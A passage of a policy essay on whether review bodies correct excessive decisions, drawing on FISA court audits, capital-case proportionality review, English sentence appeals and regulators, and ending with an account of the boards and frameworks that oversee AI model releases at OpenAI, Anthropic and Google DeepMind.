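In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four, an initial application and three renewals. Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, testified that the first contained seven significant inaccuracies or omissions and that the total had reached 17 by the last. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency for years and had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The renewals also did not mention that a source behind the main allegations had cast doubt on them in an FBI interview.

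The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) recorded the Justice Department's new view that there had been too little evidence for probable cause by the time of the last two renewals, "if not earlier". The court understood the government to have concluded that those two authorizations were invalid. The government apparently took no position on the other two. So at least two of the four authorizations were excessive, and the judges had approved both without catching the problem.

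Investigators chose the Page applications because they were controversial, so nobody should generalize from them to thousands of others. The inspector general's auditors therefore examined 29 approved applications from eight field offices. FBI rules, adopted in 2001 after the court complained of errors in 75 counterterrorism applications, require agents to keep a Woods file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the Woods files for four of the applications. Auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application.

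Many of these problems turned out to be gaps in the paperwork. The FBI later found support elsewhere for 209 statements that lacked it in the Woods files. After further checks, the Justice Department told the court about a separate 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It considered four material, meaning relevant to the finding of probable cause, but thought that none undermined that finding. One of the four was a claim that a target supported a group, when the evidence indicated support for a cause.

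These reviews suggest that the court probably catches only a small share of factual errors. The exact share can't be calculated from them, because auditors looking at approved applications cannot count the errors that the court's staff had already removed. But 93 of the errors that the department called non-material were departures from source documents, and a judge who relies on the government's account of those documents will seldom notice such errors.

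An application can contain a wrong date and still establish probable cause, so the catch rate for excessive requests is a separate matter. If the department is right, none of the 29 was excessive in that sense. But the department had filed the applications itself, and the inspector general did not judge whether the errors mattered. Even a random sample of 29 with no excessive requests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent, and this sample was not random. With the 2016 refusal rate of 0.5 percent, the formula for d gives 100 percent if no excessive requests were approved and about 5 percent if a tenth of applications were excessive and approved, so the audit barely narrows the possible catch rate.

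The Page case also gives mixed evidence about anticipatory compliance. In August 2016, FBI lawyers thought probable cause was a "close call", and the team did not apply. It went ahead in September, after receiving new allegations. Waiting for a stronger case is the restraint that Waxman describes. But team members told the inspector general that they had expected close scrutiny of the applications, and they still left out facts that weakened their case. They may have expected the court to test the argument on paper, but not expected anyone to check it against the files. Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had intended misconduct, so they may instead have been careless, and the model of a calculating official does not describe careless people well.

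The FBI and the Justice Department checked some applications against the evidence after approval, but they told field offices in advance which ones, so agents had time to collect missing documents. The checks still found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. FBI headquarters made little use of the results, so an agent who knew how the checks worked had little reason to worry about an incomplete file.

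### Who is deterred in a capital case?

Comparative review can hardly deter the jury in a capital case. Jurors serve once, and if a court reduces the sentence years later, they face no consequences and may never hear about it. Review could even make them less careful, if they think that someone else will correct a mistake. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated a death sentence because the prosecutor had told the jurors that their decision was not final and that the state's supreme court would review it.

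Prosecutors come before the court repeatedly. After a reversal, they may have to go through another penalty phase, finding witnesses again and preparing victims' relatives, or settle for less than the original sentence. A prosecutor who expects the court to find a death sentence disproportionate therefore has a reason not to seek one. If comparative review deters excessive death sentences, it should do so mainly by affecting charging decisions, and the deterred cases would never reach the court or count in its reversal rate.

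There is little evidence that prosecutors look ahead to what a reviewing court would do. They do look ahead to what a jury would do, as Baldus found in New Jersey, but a jury is a much more immediate threat than an appeal court. In New Mexico, prosecutors failed to get a death sentence in 71 percent of the cases that reached a penalty phase. Nationally, courts found death sentences disproportionate 3.8 percent of the time, and those findings came much later, when the prosecutor who had won the sentence might no longer be in office.

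Florida should be the best place to look for deterrence, because its court reduced so many death sentences. By the time of *Yacob* in 2014, the court had repeatedly spared defendants who killed during robberies that went wrong, yet prosecutors had still sought and won a death sentence against Yacob. At least some prosecutors were therefore not deterred. Others may have been, but nobody can find their cases by reading appeal decisions. The higher reversal rates in states that imposed death more often don't settle the question either. Reversals may not have deterred prosecutors there, or those prosecutors may simply have brought weaker cases.

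Death sentences have fallen steeply across the country since the 1990s, but several states dropped comparative review around the same time, so the review is unlikely to be the main cause. A better test would follow one kind of murder, such as unplanned shootings during robberies, and compare how often prosecutors sought death before and after a court began reducing those sentences. It would need records of cases in which prosecutors could have sought death but did not. The studies of reversals discussed so far were not designed to do this, and it remains a reasonable guess that review discourages prosecutors from seeking death.

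### High reversal rates and Meta's Oversight Board

A high reversal rate can also mislead, especially when a reviewer picks its own cases. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and its other platforms. Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust. Users who lose an appeal within Meta can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals in some years and decides only a small number. It has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has decided.

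The reversal rate here mostly reflects how the Board chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send it 300,000 appeals in a year and that Meta was wrong in 9,000 of them. The Board takes 50 cases that look wrong or raise a hard question, and overturns 40. Its reversal rate is 80 percent, but

share of wrong decisions corrected = 40 ÷ 9,000 = 0.4 percent.

If Meta had been wrong in 90,000 appeals, the Board could have taken the same 50 cases and reported the same 80 percent. The rate therefore does not measure how often Meta errs or how many errors the Board catches.

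The Board could still have a large effect, because it looks for cases that matter beyond the individual user and recommends changes to Meta's rules. One ruling that leads Meta to change a rule could correct thousands of decisions. To detect that effect, someone would have to look at how Meta handles the posts the Board never sees. By contrast, where comparative review is mandatory, state courts review every death sentence, so their low reversal rates at least don't result from choosing easy cases to affirm.

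### Four tests

If a reviewer comments on drafts before approving the final versions, outsiders can compare the two to see whether it narrowed what applicants asked for. The surveillance court's partial refusals are better evidence of narrowing than its modifications, because a modification may only add a reporting requirement, while a partial refusal means the court rejected some of the targets, places or types of collection. The court partly refused 15 applications in 2025, about 6 percent of the total. This test can mislead, because applicants who expect the reviewer to cut something can pad their requests. It does not apply to appeal courts reviewing death sentences, which have no draft stage.

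Independent re-review directly estimates how many excessive decisions a reviewer has approved. Someone outside the process draws a random sample of approved decisions, examines the underlying evidence as well as the file the reviewer saw, and decides which should have failed. The inspector general's audit came close, but it lacked a random sample and an independent judgment of which errors mattered. The sample may also need to be large. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 percent of approvals were excessive, an auditor would need to examine about 300 and find no excessive ones. People can also disagree about which death sentences are excessive, so the result depends on the auditor's standard as well as the court's.

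Testers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Airports test security staff this way, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If testers plant 50 errors and the reviewer catches 40, then d is about 80 percent for errors of that kind. Officials cannot simply send a court false sworn statements, but a court could agree to let its own staff mix invented applications with real ones. Nobody can ask a jury to sentence a fictional defendant to death, but a court could ask retired judges to review old case files in which some of the sentences had been altered. Testers should plant some errors that are visible in the application and others that only the underlying evidence would reveal, because a surveillance judge might do well on the first kind and miss nearly all of the second.

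The remaining test is whether Florida prosecutors sought death more often after *Lawrence* ended proportionality review in 2020, in the kinds of cases where the court used to reduce sentences. An increase would suggest that the review had been restraining them, while no change would suggest that it had little effect. The comparison would have to allow for the pandemic, which delayed trials, and for Florida's 2023 decision to let juries recommend death without a unanimous vote.

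A change of judges can also be informative, as it was in California after Rose Bird left the court. The surveillance court changes its duty judge every week, which should make comparisons easier. Clarke argues that judges' political leanings don't explain the approval rate, because approvals of ordinary wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants don't vary with the judge's politics. But by Clarke's own reasoning, experienced applicants adjust to what judges will accept, so approval rates could stay near 100 percent under both strict and lax judges. A better test would be to compare how often each judge narrows a request, and what the government asks for when it knows who will be on duty.

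## Which design features change what a reviewer does?

The English Court of Appeal reduces sentences far more often than American courts find death sentences disproportionate. From October 2024 through September 2025, it allowed 387 of the 722 sentence appeals it heard (54 percent), according to the Judicial Office's *A Review of the Year in the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026). Britain has no death penalty, so most of these appeals are about the length of a prison term. The usual ground is that the sentence is "manifestly excessive".

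The 54 percent covers only cases that got past a filter. Defendants need permission to appeal a sentence, and a single High Court judge considers the application first. That year the single judges refused 1,660 of 2,358 applications, gave permission in 507 and referred 191 to the full court. Measured against the 2,580 applications the court received, the success rate is much lower:

387 ÷ 2,580 = 15 percent.

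This figure is approximate because some of the appeals began in an earlier year. Parallel Parliament's *Crown Court* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that the Ministry of Justice lacks the information to calculate what share of sentences in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, are appealed, so the rate for all sentences can't be worked out. The 15 percent isn't directly comparable with the 3.8 percent found in death cases, because American courts review every death sentence, whereas English defendants decide whether to apply. But the English court does routinely set aside excessive sentences.

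To correct an excessive sentence, a reviewer has to notice the excess, be free to disagree with the first decision, be willing to do so, and ensure that the correction lasts. Nine design features could help with one or more of these. The evidence for each feature is rated "strong" if the record of a real review body directly shows its effect, "suggestive" if the record is consistent with an effect but has other good explanations, and "only argued" if it rests mainly on reasoning.

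### Full information on comparable cases

A reviewer who doesn't know how similar cases ended can't tell whether a decision is out of line. Yet the English appeal court reviews sentences without a database of past ones. In *R v Hallam* (2025), an appeal by climate protesters, the judges thought the sentences in other cases were unlikely to help because each case depends on its own facts. They also warned that using an earlier three-year sentence as a benchmark could push sentences up.

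English judges can do this partly because sentencing guidelines give them starting points for common offenses, so much of the comparing is already done. Shearman Bowen's *The Court of Appeal reduces our client's sentence* (2026) describes a man convicted in a case involving 17 kilograms of cocaine. The trial judge started at 15 years for that quantity and took off a third for an early guilty plea. His lawyers argued that the judge had not properly allowed for his personal mitigation, and the Court of Appeal reduced the sentence. They could make that argument without finding other dealers who had received less.

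Information about the case itself may matter more. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body, investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send a case back to the appeal courts if it finds important evidence or arguments that nobody raised before. According to the CCRC (2025), the courts heard 27 appeals that it had referred in 2024–25 and allowed 18, or 67 percent. The Court of Appeal allowed 37 percent of all conviction appeals it heard from October 2024 through September 2025. But the commission refers only cases that it thinks might succeed, so its investigations can't explain the whole difference.

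Some evidence suggests that giving reviewers information changes what they do. The evidence is weaker for comparative databases, since New Jersey's court found no death sentence disproportionate in nearly a decade of using one.

### A standard of review that allows fresh judgment

The standard of review determines whether reviewers ask if a decision is right or only if a reasonable person could have made it. Under the more deferential standard, they may have to uphold a decision they think is wrong.

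In *R v Gordon* (2025), the Court of Appeal deferred to the trial judge. A man with mental health difficulties and no previous convictions had stabbed his father. The judge imposed an order restricting his release from hospital, which the expert witnesses had not recommended. The Court of Appeal accepted that the judge should have explained why the order was necessary, but upheld it because the decision was not irrational and was reasonably open to him. If the court had decided the question afresh, it might have followed the experts.

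The wording of a standard doesn't determine how judges apply it, though. Under the "manifestly excessive" standard, the English court is supposed to leave small excesses alone, yet it allows most of the sentence appeals it hears. Under American statutes, state courts decide for themselves whether a death sentence is excessive, which sounds less deferential, but they rarely find a sentence excessive. New Mexico's court reached different results when it changed its test in 2019, but by then the state had also abolished the death penalty for future murders. The evidence that the standard matters is therefore only suggestive.

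### Someone to argue the other side

An opponent has a reason to look for weaknesses that the applicant would rather not mention. The U.S. surveillance court is a good place to test this because for decades it heard almost only from the government. Since 2015, the law has required it to appoint an outside lawyer, called an amicus curiae (friend of the court), when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge finds the appointment "not appropriate".

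*Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) covers roughly the first five years of the new law. The court and its appeal court had brought in outside lawyers only twice in the 35 years before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. They made six appointments in the next two years, then 17 in 13 cases under the new law, including some where the same lawyer served again on appeal. According to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, the questions included whether the government could keep phone records after the law changed and whether it could use semi-automated methods to vet immigrants without any suspicion.

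The judges mostly rejected the outside lawyers' arguments. Patel and Koreh found that the judges forced changes only when overwhelming evidence showed that the government had broken the rules, and that most of those changes were fairly modest procedural requirements. But the judges had to engage with arguments about civil liberties, and the public could read some of their answers.

Patel and Koreh measured success partly by whether judges became less likely to endorse the government's position. By that measure, outside lawyers would fail even if the government was usually right about the law. The court had also released briefs from only six of the 13 cases, so the quality of the rejected arguments is hard to judge.

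The judges also decided when they needed an opponent. In the first published decision after the 2015 law, Judge Dennis Saylor agreed that the case raised the kind of question that would normally call for an outside lawyer, but he declined to appoint one because he thought the answer was obvious. Patel and Koreh object that Congress let judges skip an appointment that was inappropriate, not one they considered unnecessary. Saylor's reading also has a practical drawback, because an opponent is most useful when a judge is confident but wrong.

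John Cline, a defense lawyer, resigned from the pool of outside lawyers after more than two years without a case. When Patel and Koreh wrote, no published decision showed an outside lawyer taking part in an application to monitor an individual, the kind the FBI made against Carter Page.

In 2024, Congress extended the duty to cover certifications under Section 702, the program for collecting foreigners' communications overseas without individual warrants. A certification sets out a category of intelligence the government wants to collect, and the court reviews the general rules for collecting it. The judge must appoint an outside lawyer unless that would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, and no case in which a judge relied on an exception.

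In February 2025, the court denied a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking, then approved one in April, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. The denial came after the duty to appoint an outside lawyer was extended, but the timing can't show that such a lawyer persuaded the judge. Overall, the evidence suggests, but does not establish, that an opponent changes decisions.

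### Members who cannot be punished for refusing

Reviewers who could lose their jobs for refusing have a reason to approve. Judges on the surveillance court are well protected from this pressure because they already have life tenure as federal judges. The Chief Justice appoints them to the court for a single seven-year term, so they have no reappointment to worry about. They still very rarely refuse an application outright, so protection alone doesn't make reviewers refuse often.

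Officials can also sideline reviewers by not consulting them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some drugs, but it usually chooses which drugs. In 2025 it held only seven of these meetings, fewer than usual, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Those figures are not evidence that the agency was punishing its advisers, but an expert who wants to be consulted again might hesitate to be difficult.

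The case for protecting reviewers from removal rests on argument rather than demonstrated effects. Elected judges have lost their seats over capital cases, but Blume and Eisenberg found no substantial link between how states choose their judges and how often those judges grant relief.

### Published reasons

Writing reasons can make it harder for a reviewer to approve a bad decision, and publishing them lets outsiders check the reviewer. For example, before the European Commission proposes a major law, its staff write an impact assessment, a study of the likely effects. The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reads the draft and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations or negative. The Board later publishes the opinion, so readers can see which weaknesses it identified and whether the Commission dealt with them.

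Reasons can also become formulaic, as in Georgia's one-sentence comparison in *Walker*. In the surveillance court, publication has mostly helped critics. Patel and Koreh could challenge Saylor's reading of the law because his opinion was public. But their study doesn't show that judges refused more often once they knew outsiders might read their opinions.

Publicity doesn't reliably make the people under review more careful either. Sweden's Better Regulation Council, which judges the government's impact assessments, found 41 percent acceptable in 2025, down from around 60 percent in recent years (*Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise*, 2026). The council may have become stricter, or the proposals may have been harder to assess, but years of criticism did not prevent the fall. The claim that published reasons make reviewers stricter is therefore supported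 only by argument.

### Remedies short of total refusal

A reviewer who can only say yes or no has to reject a whole request because of one fault or let the fault through, and many will let it through. The English Court of Appeal can instead replace a sentence with a shorter one. Wilberforce Chambers' *Success for Nick Peacock in the Court of Appeal Criminal Division* (2025) reports an appeal by a man sentenced to 15 years for sexual offenses against a child. The judges cut the total to ten years and did not have to choose between 15 years and nothing.

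The same court allowed only 37 percent of conviction appeals, where success usually means quashing the verdict. That fits the idea that judges correct decisions more often when the correction is small, but they may also be reluctant to disturb a jury's verdict for other reasons.

Reviewers elsewhere use mild remedies much more than outright refusal. In 2024 the surveillance court modified 72 proposed orders and refused 15 in part, but refused none in full. The European Medicines Agency gave positive opinions on 104 human medicines in 2025, according to Haigney (2026), in *EMA Approved 104 Human Medicines in 2025*. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports seven negative opinions and 22 withdrawn applications. Leaving out the withdrawals gives a refusal rate of

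7 ÷ (104 + 7) = 6 percent.

If every withdrawal was really an expected refusal, the rate would be

(7 + 22) ÷ (104 + 7 + 22) = 22 percent.

The true figure probably lies between the two, because companies also withdraw drugs for commercial reasons.

Reviewers can also ask for another attempt. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76 percent of priority drug applications and 68 percent of standard ones filed in the 2024 fiscal year, according to preliminary figures. A company that fails this round can usually fix the problem and resubmit.

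The Regulatory Scrutiny Board does something similar, because a negative opinion sends the draft back for revision. Its *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* is a second opinion on changes to the rules on what investment funds must disclose about their environmental and social effects. The verdict was "positive with reservations", so the revised draft could proceed, but the Board still found faults in it. The Board also tracks how the average quality of assessments changes between the first and second submissions. It scores the assessments itself, so an improvement might partly mean that officials have learned what the Board likes.

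Strong evidence shows that reviewers readily use mild remedies. It is less certain that they catch more excess overall, because they might otherwise have refused some of the cases they trim.

### Power that others cannot override

If someone else can ignore a refusal, the reviewer is only giving advice. The FDA went against its expert committees in three of the seven cases they considered in 2025, approving two drugs after negative votes and rejecting one after a positive vote. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports a rate of 16 percent for 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, and the agency may have been right each time, but the committees could not stop the approval of a drug they advised against.

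The Swedish Better Regulation Council can't block a proposal either. It rejected 59 percent of the assessments it judged in 2025. On refusal rate alone, it looks far stricter than any American court reviewing death sentences, but the government could still go ahead with every proposal whose assessment was rejected. The council hopes to get better results by seeing drafts earlier and being able to ask to see deficient assessments again. The EU's Board has somewhat more power because the Commission normally needs a positive opinion from it to proceed, though the Commission's political leaders can still go ahead after two negative opinions.

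There is strong evidence that binding power changes outcomes, but it could also make reviewers say no less often. Advisers may object more readily when they know their objection won't stop anything, and a judge whose refusal would end a surveillance operation may be more cautious about refusing.

### Enough time and staff

Reviewers with too many cases have to rely on what the parties tell them. In the English court, specialist staff summarize all but the most complex sentence cases for the judges. The staff often notice an unlawful sentence that the trial judge and the lawyers on both sides missed, sometimes when the defendant has appealed only against the conviction.

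The court's backlog also grew, from 1,962 outstanding applications in 2020–21 to 3,593 in 2024–25. The court allowed about 60 percent of sentence appeals in each of four consecutive years, then 54 percent in the next. The heavier workload may have made the judges less inclined to intervene, but more defendants were also applying without a lawyer, and their appeals may have been weaker. The evidence that time and staff affect what a reviewer does is only suggestive.

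### Feedback on how past decisions turned out

A reviewer who never learns which approvals were mistakes can repeat them indefinitely. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans are a useful example, because auditors started checking them much more thoroughly. Before 2023, the Justice Department generally looked at 90 days of searches at each office it visited, and it reached some smaller offices only once every four years. A 2024 law requires it to review, within 180 days, every such search that the FBI identifies, and in practice it reviews them weekly.

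The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) thinks these audits catch problems earlier and have probably helped improve compliance. But the FBI's rules and training requirements also became stricter, so the audits may account for only part of the improvement.

Even if the audits checked every recorded search, they could still miss searches that the system didn't record. From 2014 the FBI had a filter that let analysts narrow their search results. In 2025 the Justice Department decided that using it counted as a new search, but the system had not recorded those searches. Auditors had noticed the problem on a visit to a field office in August 2024. The PCLOB thinks the risk to privacy was probably small, because the filter nearly always returned part of what the analyst had already found.

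Most of this feedback goes to the FBI, and the court learns about problems through government reports. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gets feedback more directly because it also reviews evaluations of laws already in force. The file on investment funds included an evaluation of the existing rules, so the Board could see how they had worked while it considered the proposed changes. The evidence that feedback improves decisions is suggestive, and it is stronger for decisions made by the people under review than for those made by the reviewer.

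### Where the features conflict

Publicity is hard to combine with confidentiality. The surveillance court can't publish a full opinion without revealing whom the government is watching or how, so it releases edited versions, and outsiders can't fully evaluate its reasoning. Publishing every exchange over a draft might also make reviewers less frank in their early comments, where they seem to exert much of their useful pressure. Publishing the reasons after a delay, with the sensitive parts removed, preserves some scrutiny.

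People with the expertise to review an institution have often worked for it. Patel and Koreh found that the surveillance court's pool of outside lawyers leaned heavily toward former senior officials in national security and prosecution. These lawyers know how surveillance works and can spot a weak application, but they may share the government's assumptions. A civil liberties lawyer without that background would be more independent but might not know which questions to ask. The law lets the court appoint more than one person, so it could appoint one of each in an important case.

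The option of a mild remedy can make reviewers less likely to refuse a request outright. A judge who can always add a reporting requirement may never consider whether the surveillance should happen at all. The surveillance court's handling of the drug trafficking certification is a reasonable compromise, because the court refused the first request outright but approved another less than seven weeks later.

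Having an outside lawyer argue the other side also takes time, so Congress let judges do without one if the appointment would probably cause undue delay. A busy court could therefore be without that lawyer when it has the least time to look for problems itself.

### Which features are necessary?

No single feature on the list is necessary in its full form. The English court corrects excess without a database of similar cases, and under a standard that is somewhat deferential. But a reviewer does need some way to do each of the four jobs, because failing at one undoes the others:

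share of excess corrected = share noticed × share the standard lets the reviewer correct × share the reviewer is willing to correct × share of corrections that stand.

Each factor applies only to the cases that passed the one before, so the factors multiply. If all four are 90 percent, the reviewer corrects about 66 percent of the excess. If others override nine in ten of the corrections, the last factor falls to 10 percent and the total falls to about 7 percent, even with the other three factors still at 90 percent.

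Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reach a similar view about people who oversee AI systems. They argue that an overseer must understand the system well enough to detect failures and have some means of control to prevent harm. Without these, they warn, the overseer's role may be only a formality. They base this on a review of earlier work and do not test it on particular overseers.

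A reviewer therefore needs some access to the facts, freedom to disagree, and a decision that stands. An opponent, staff and feedback help the reviewer find the facts, and each can partly replace the others. Mild remedies and job security make it easier for the reviewer to act. Published reasons mostly help other people judge the reviewer.

A body with all nine features could still defer. The surveillance court has several of them, including secure judges, its own legal staff, partial remedies and binding orders, and in some cases an outside lawyer and a published opinion. Patel and Koreh nevertheless concluded that national security carried the most weight with its judges. A judge who sincerely believes the government should usually get its way will rarely use the freedom to disagree. The choice of reviewers may therefore matter as much as the rules they work under, as the change in California's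 supreme court after Rose Bird suggests.

| Feature | How it could work | Best evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information on comparable cases | Reveals decisions that are out of line | Courts allowed 18 of 27 appeals after independent investigation in the UK, but New Jersey's database led to no reversals | Suggestive |
| Standard allowing fresh judgment | Lets the reviewer correct a decision that is wrong but not irrational | The English court upheld a poorly explained order in *Gordon* because it was not irrational | Suggestive |
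| Someone to argue the other side | Finds weaknesses that the applicant leaves out | Surveillance judges had to answer outside lawyers' arguments but mostly rejected them | Suggestive |
| Members who cannot be punished | Removes a personal reason to approve | Well-protected surveillance judges still rarely refuse outright | Only argued |
| Published reasons | Exposes weak reasoning to criticism | Critics could challenge Saylor's opinion, but there is no sign that publication led to more refusals | Only argued |
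| Remedies short of total refusal | Makes it easier to correct a partial fault | The surveillance court modified or partly refused 87 orders in 2024 and refused none in full | Strong for use, less certain for total restraint |
| Power that others cannot override | Makes the correction stick | The FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025 | Strong for outcomes |
| Enough time and staff | Lets the reviewer look beyond what the parties say | English court staff find unlawful sentences that judges and lawyers missed | Suggestive |
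| Feedback on past decisions | Reveals mistakes before they recur | FBI compliance improved as auditors began checking every recorded search for Americans' information, but rules and training changed too | Suggestive |

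## Who reviews AI deployments today, and can they stop one?

A deployment board reviews whether an AI system may be released or used. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has one with formal power to stop a release, and the board's chair has testified that it twice asked for delays. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or why. There is no public record of a board at a leading AI company refusing a release outright, but these boards publish so little that a refusal could easily have gone unnoticed.

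### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024. Its first members were Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was helping to review the work of the company he ran.

In September 2024 the committee became what OpenAI called an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests of major new models, the trained systems that products such as ChatGPT run on. The committee could delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns, but it was to oversee releases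 "along with the full board". It was therefore unclear whether the four members could delay a release that the other directors wanted.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before allowing the change. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Delaware's attorney general said the committee would have the power to stop the release of a new product. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit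 covers everyday harms, such as a chatbot that damages people's mental health, as well as catastrophic ones.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considered the reorganization a major loss for the public, has checked how well OpenAI is keeping to these conditions. The committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require precautions short of halting a release. But OpenAI has not published the contract or said which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the right extends. The company's managers apparently cannot overrule the committee, but the Foundation's board presumably could by replacing the committee's members or changing its remit.

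That matters because the two boards have nearly the same members. When the coalition wrote, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Delaware's conditions give OpenAI one year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

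OpenAI may have met that condition in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. That status would make him the second director the condition requires. He also advises the federal center that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

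The coalition's most practical complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. Without staff like the surveillance court's lawyers, the committee depends on briefings from the managers whose decisions it reviews. Taylor, who now chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this is only weak evidence of how he sees the committee.

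### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rules for handling dangerous capabilities called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

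Before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the policy required executives to tell the board and the Trust, but not to get their approval. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust. Determined directors can always overrule a chief executive, but a reviewer who has to intervene will probably stop fewer releases than one whose approval is required. The Trust's influence was even less direct, because electing different directors takes time.

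Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has used internal councils. Its chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, one of the laboratory's founders, has led a separate council on the risks of more general AI. Under the laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that had reached one of the listed dangerous capabilities could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepted its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The framework listed these councils as examples of such bodies but did not specify which one would make the final decision.

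Executives on an internal council know the models well and can quickly ask for more tests, but they work for the company that wants the release. OpenAI's committee members are further from management, which should make it easier for them to refuse a release but harder to notice what managers have left out.

### Algorithm review boards in 2023

Hospitals and banks already had internal review boards before these arrangements took shape. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in the summer of 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Eight worked in organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms, and five of those boards could decide whether a project went ahead.

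The five boards with the power to decide were all in health care or finance. The government board, the technology company's board and one health board had no such power. Of the other three health boards, one decided by majority vote, one by unanimous vote, and one left the decision to its co-chairs. Both finance boards approved by consensus. A single doubtful member can block approval when the vote must be unanimous, but can be outvoted when a majority is enough.

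The sample cannot show how common such boards are, because the researchers contacted 35 people and deliberately looked for those likely to take part in responsible AI work. Only one of the eight boards was at a technology company, and reviewing a hospital's prediction tool is quite different from reviewing a general-purpose model that millions of people will use.

Nearly every interviewee whose organization had a board had trouble defining success for it. One finance interviewee used the absence of public failures, which is as ambiguous as a low reversal rate. A health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is more useful but leaves out the ones it missed. Hadley and colleagues do not report how often any board refused a project. Thirteen of their 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and making money, and the paper reports that enforcing responsibility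 was especially hard where the board could not make the final decision.

### What the companies' written frameworks commit them to

Most of what outsiders know about power inside the large AI companies comes from their frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The risk governance score included board oversight, along with audit, decision-making and transparency.

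The median company scored 20 percent on governance, but a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues concluded that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and many companies had promised only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development.

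These scores measure written promises, which may be better or worse than what companies do. The benchmark also came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so it reflects their view of good risk management. A framework can also omit a power that a review body has. OpenAI's committee gained its authority to halt releases from the agreements with the two attorneys general, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated its framework to mention that authority.

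Under a California law, SB 53, a large AI developer that breaks its published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI limited its exposure to these fines by publishing a second, narrower framework in May 2026 for complying with the law. OpenAI could be fined for breaking that framework, but the stronger commitments in its older Preparedness Framework, such as halting development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, may remain voluntary.

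### Voluntary federal review and the White House accord

Under an executive order of June 2026, the federal government can examine some advanced models before release, but only if the developer agrees. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House has not published the rules, so it is largely unclear how officials conduct the reviews or what they do if they find a serious problem.

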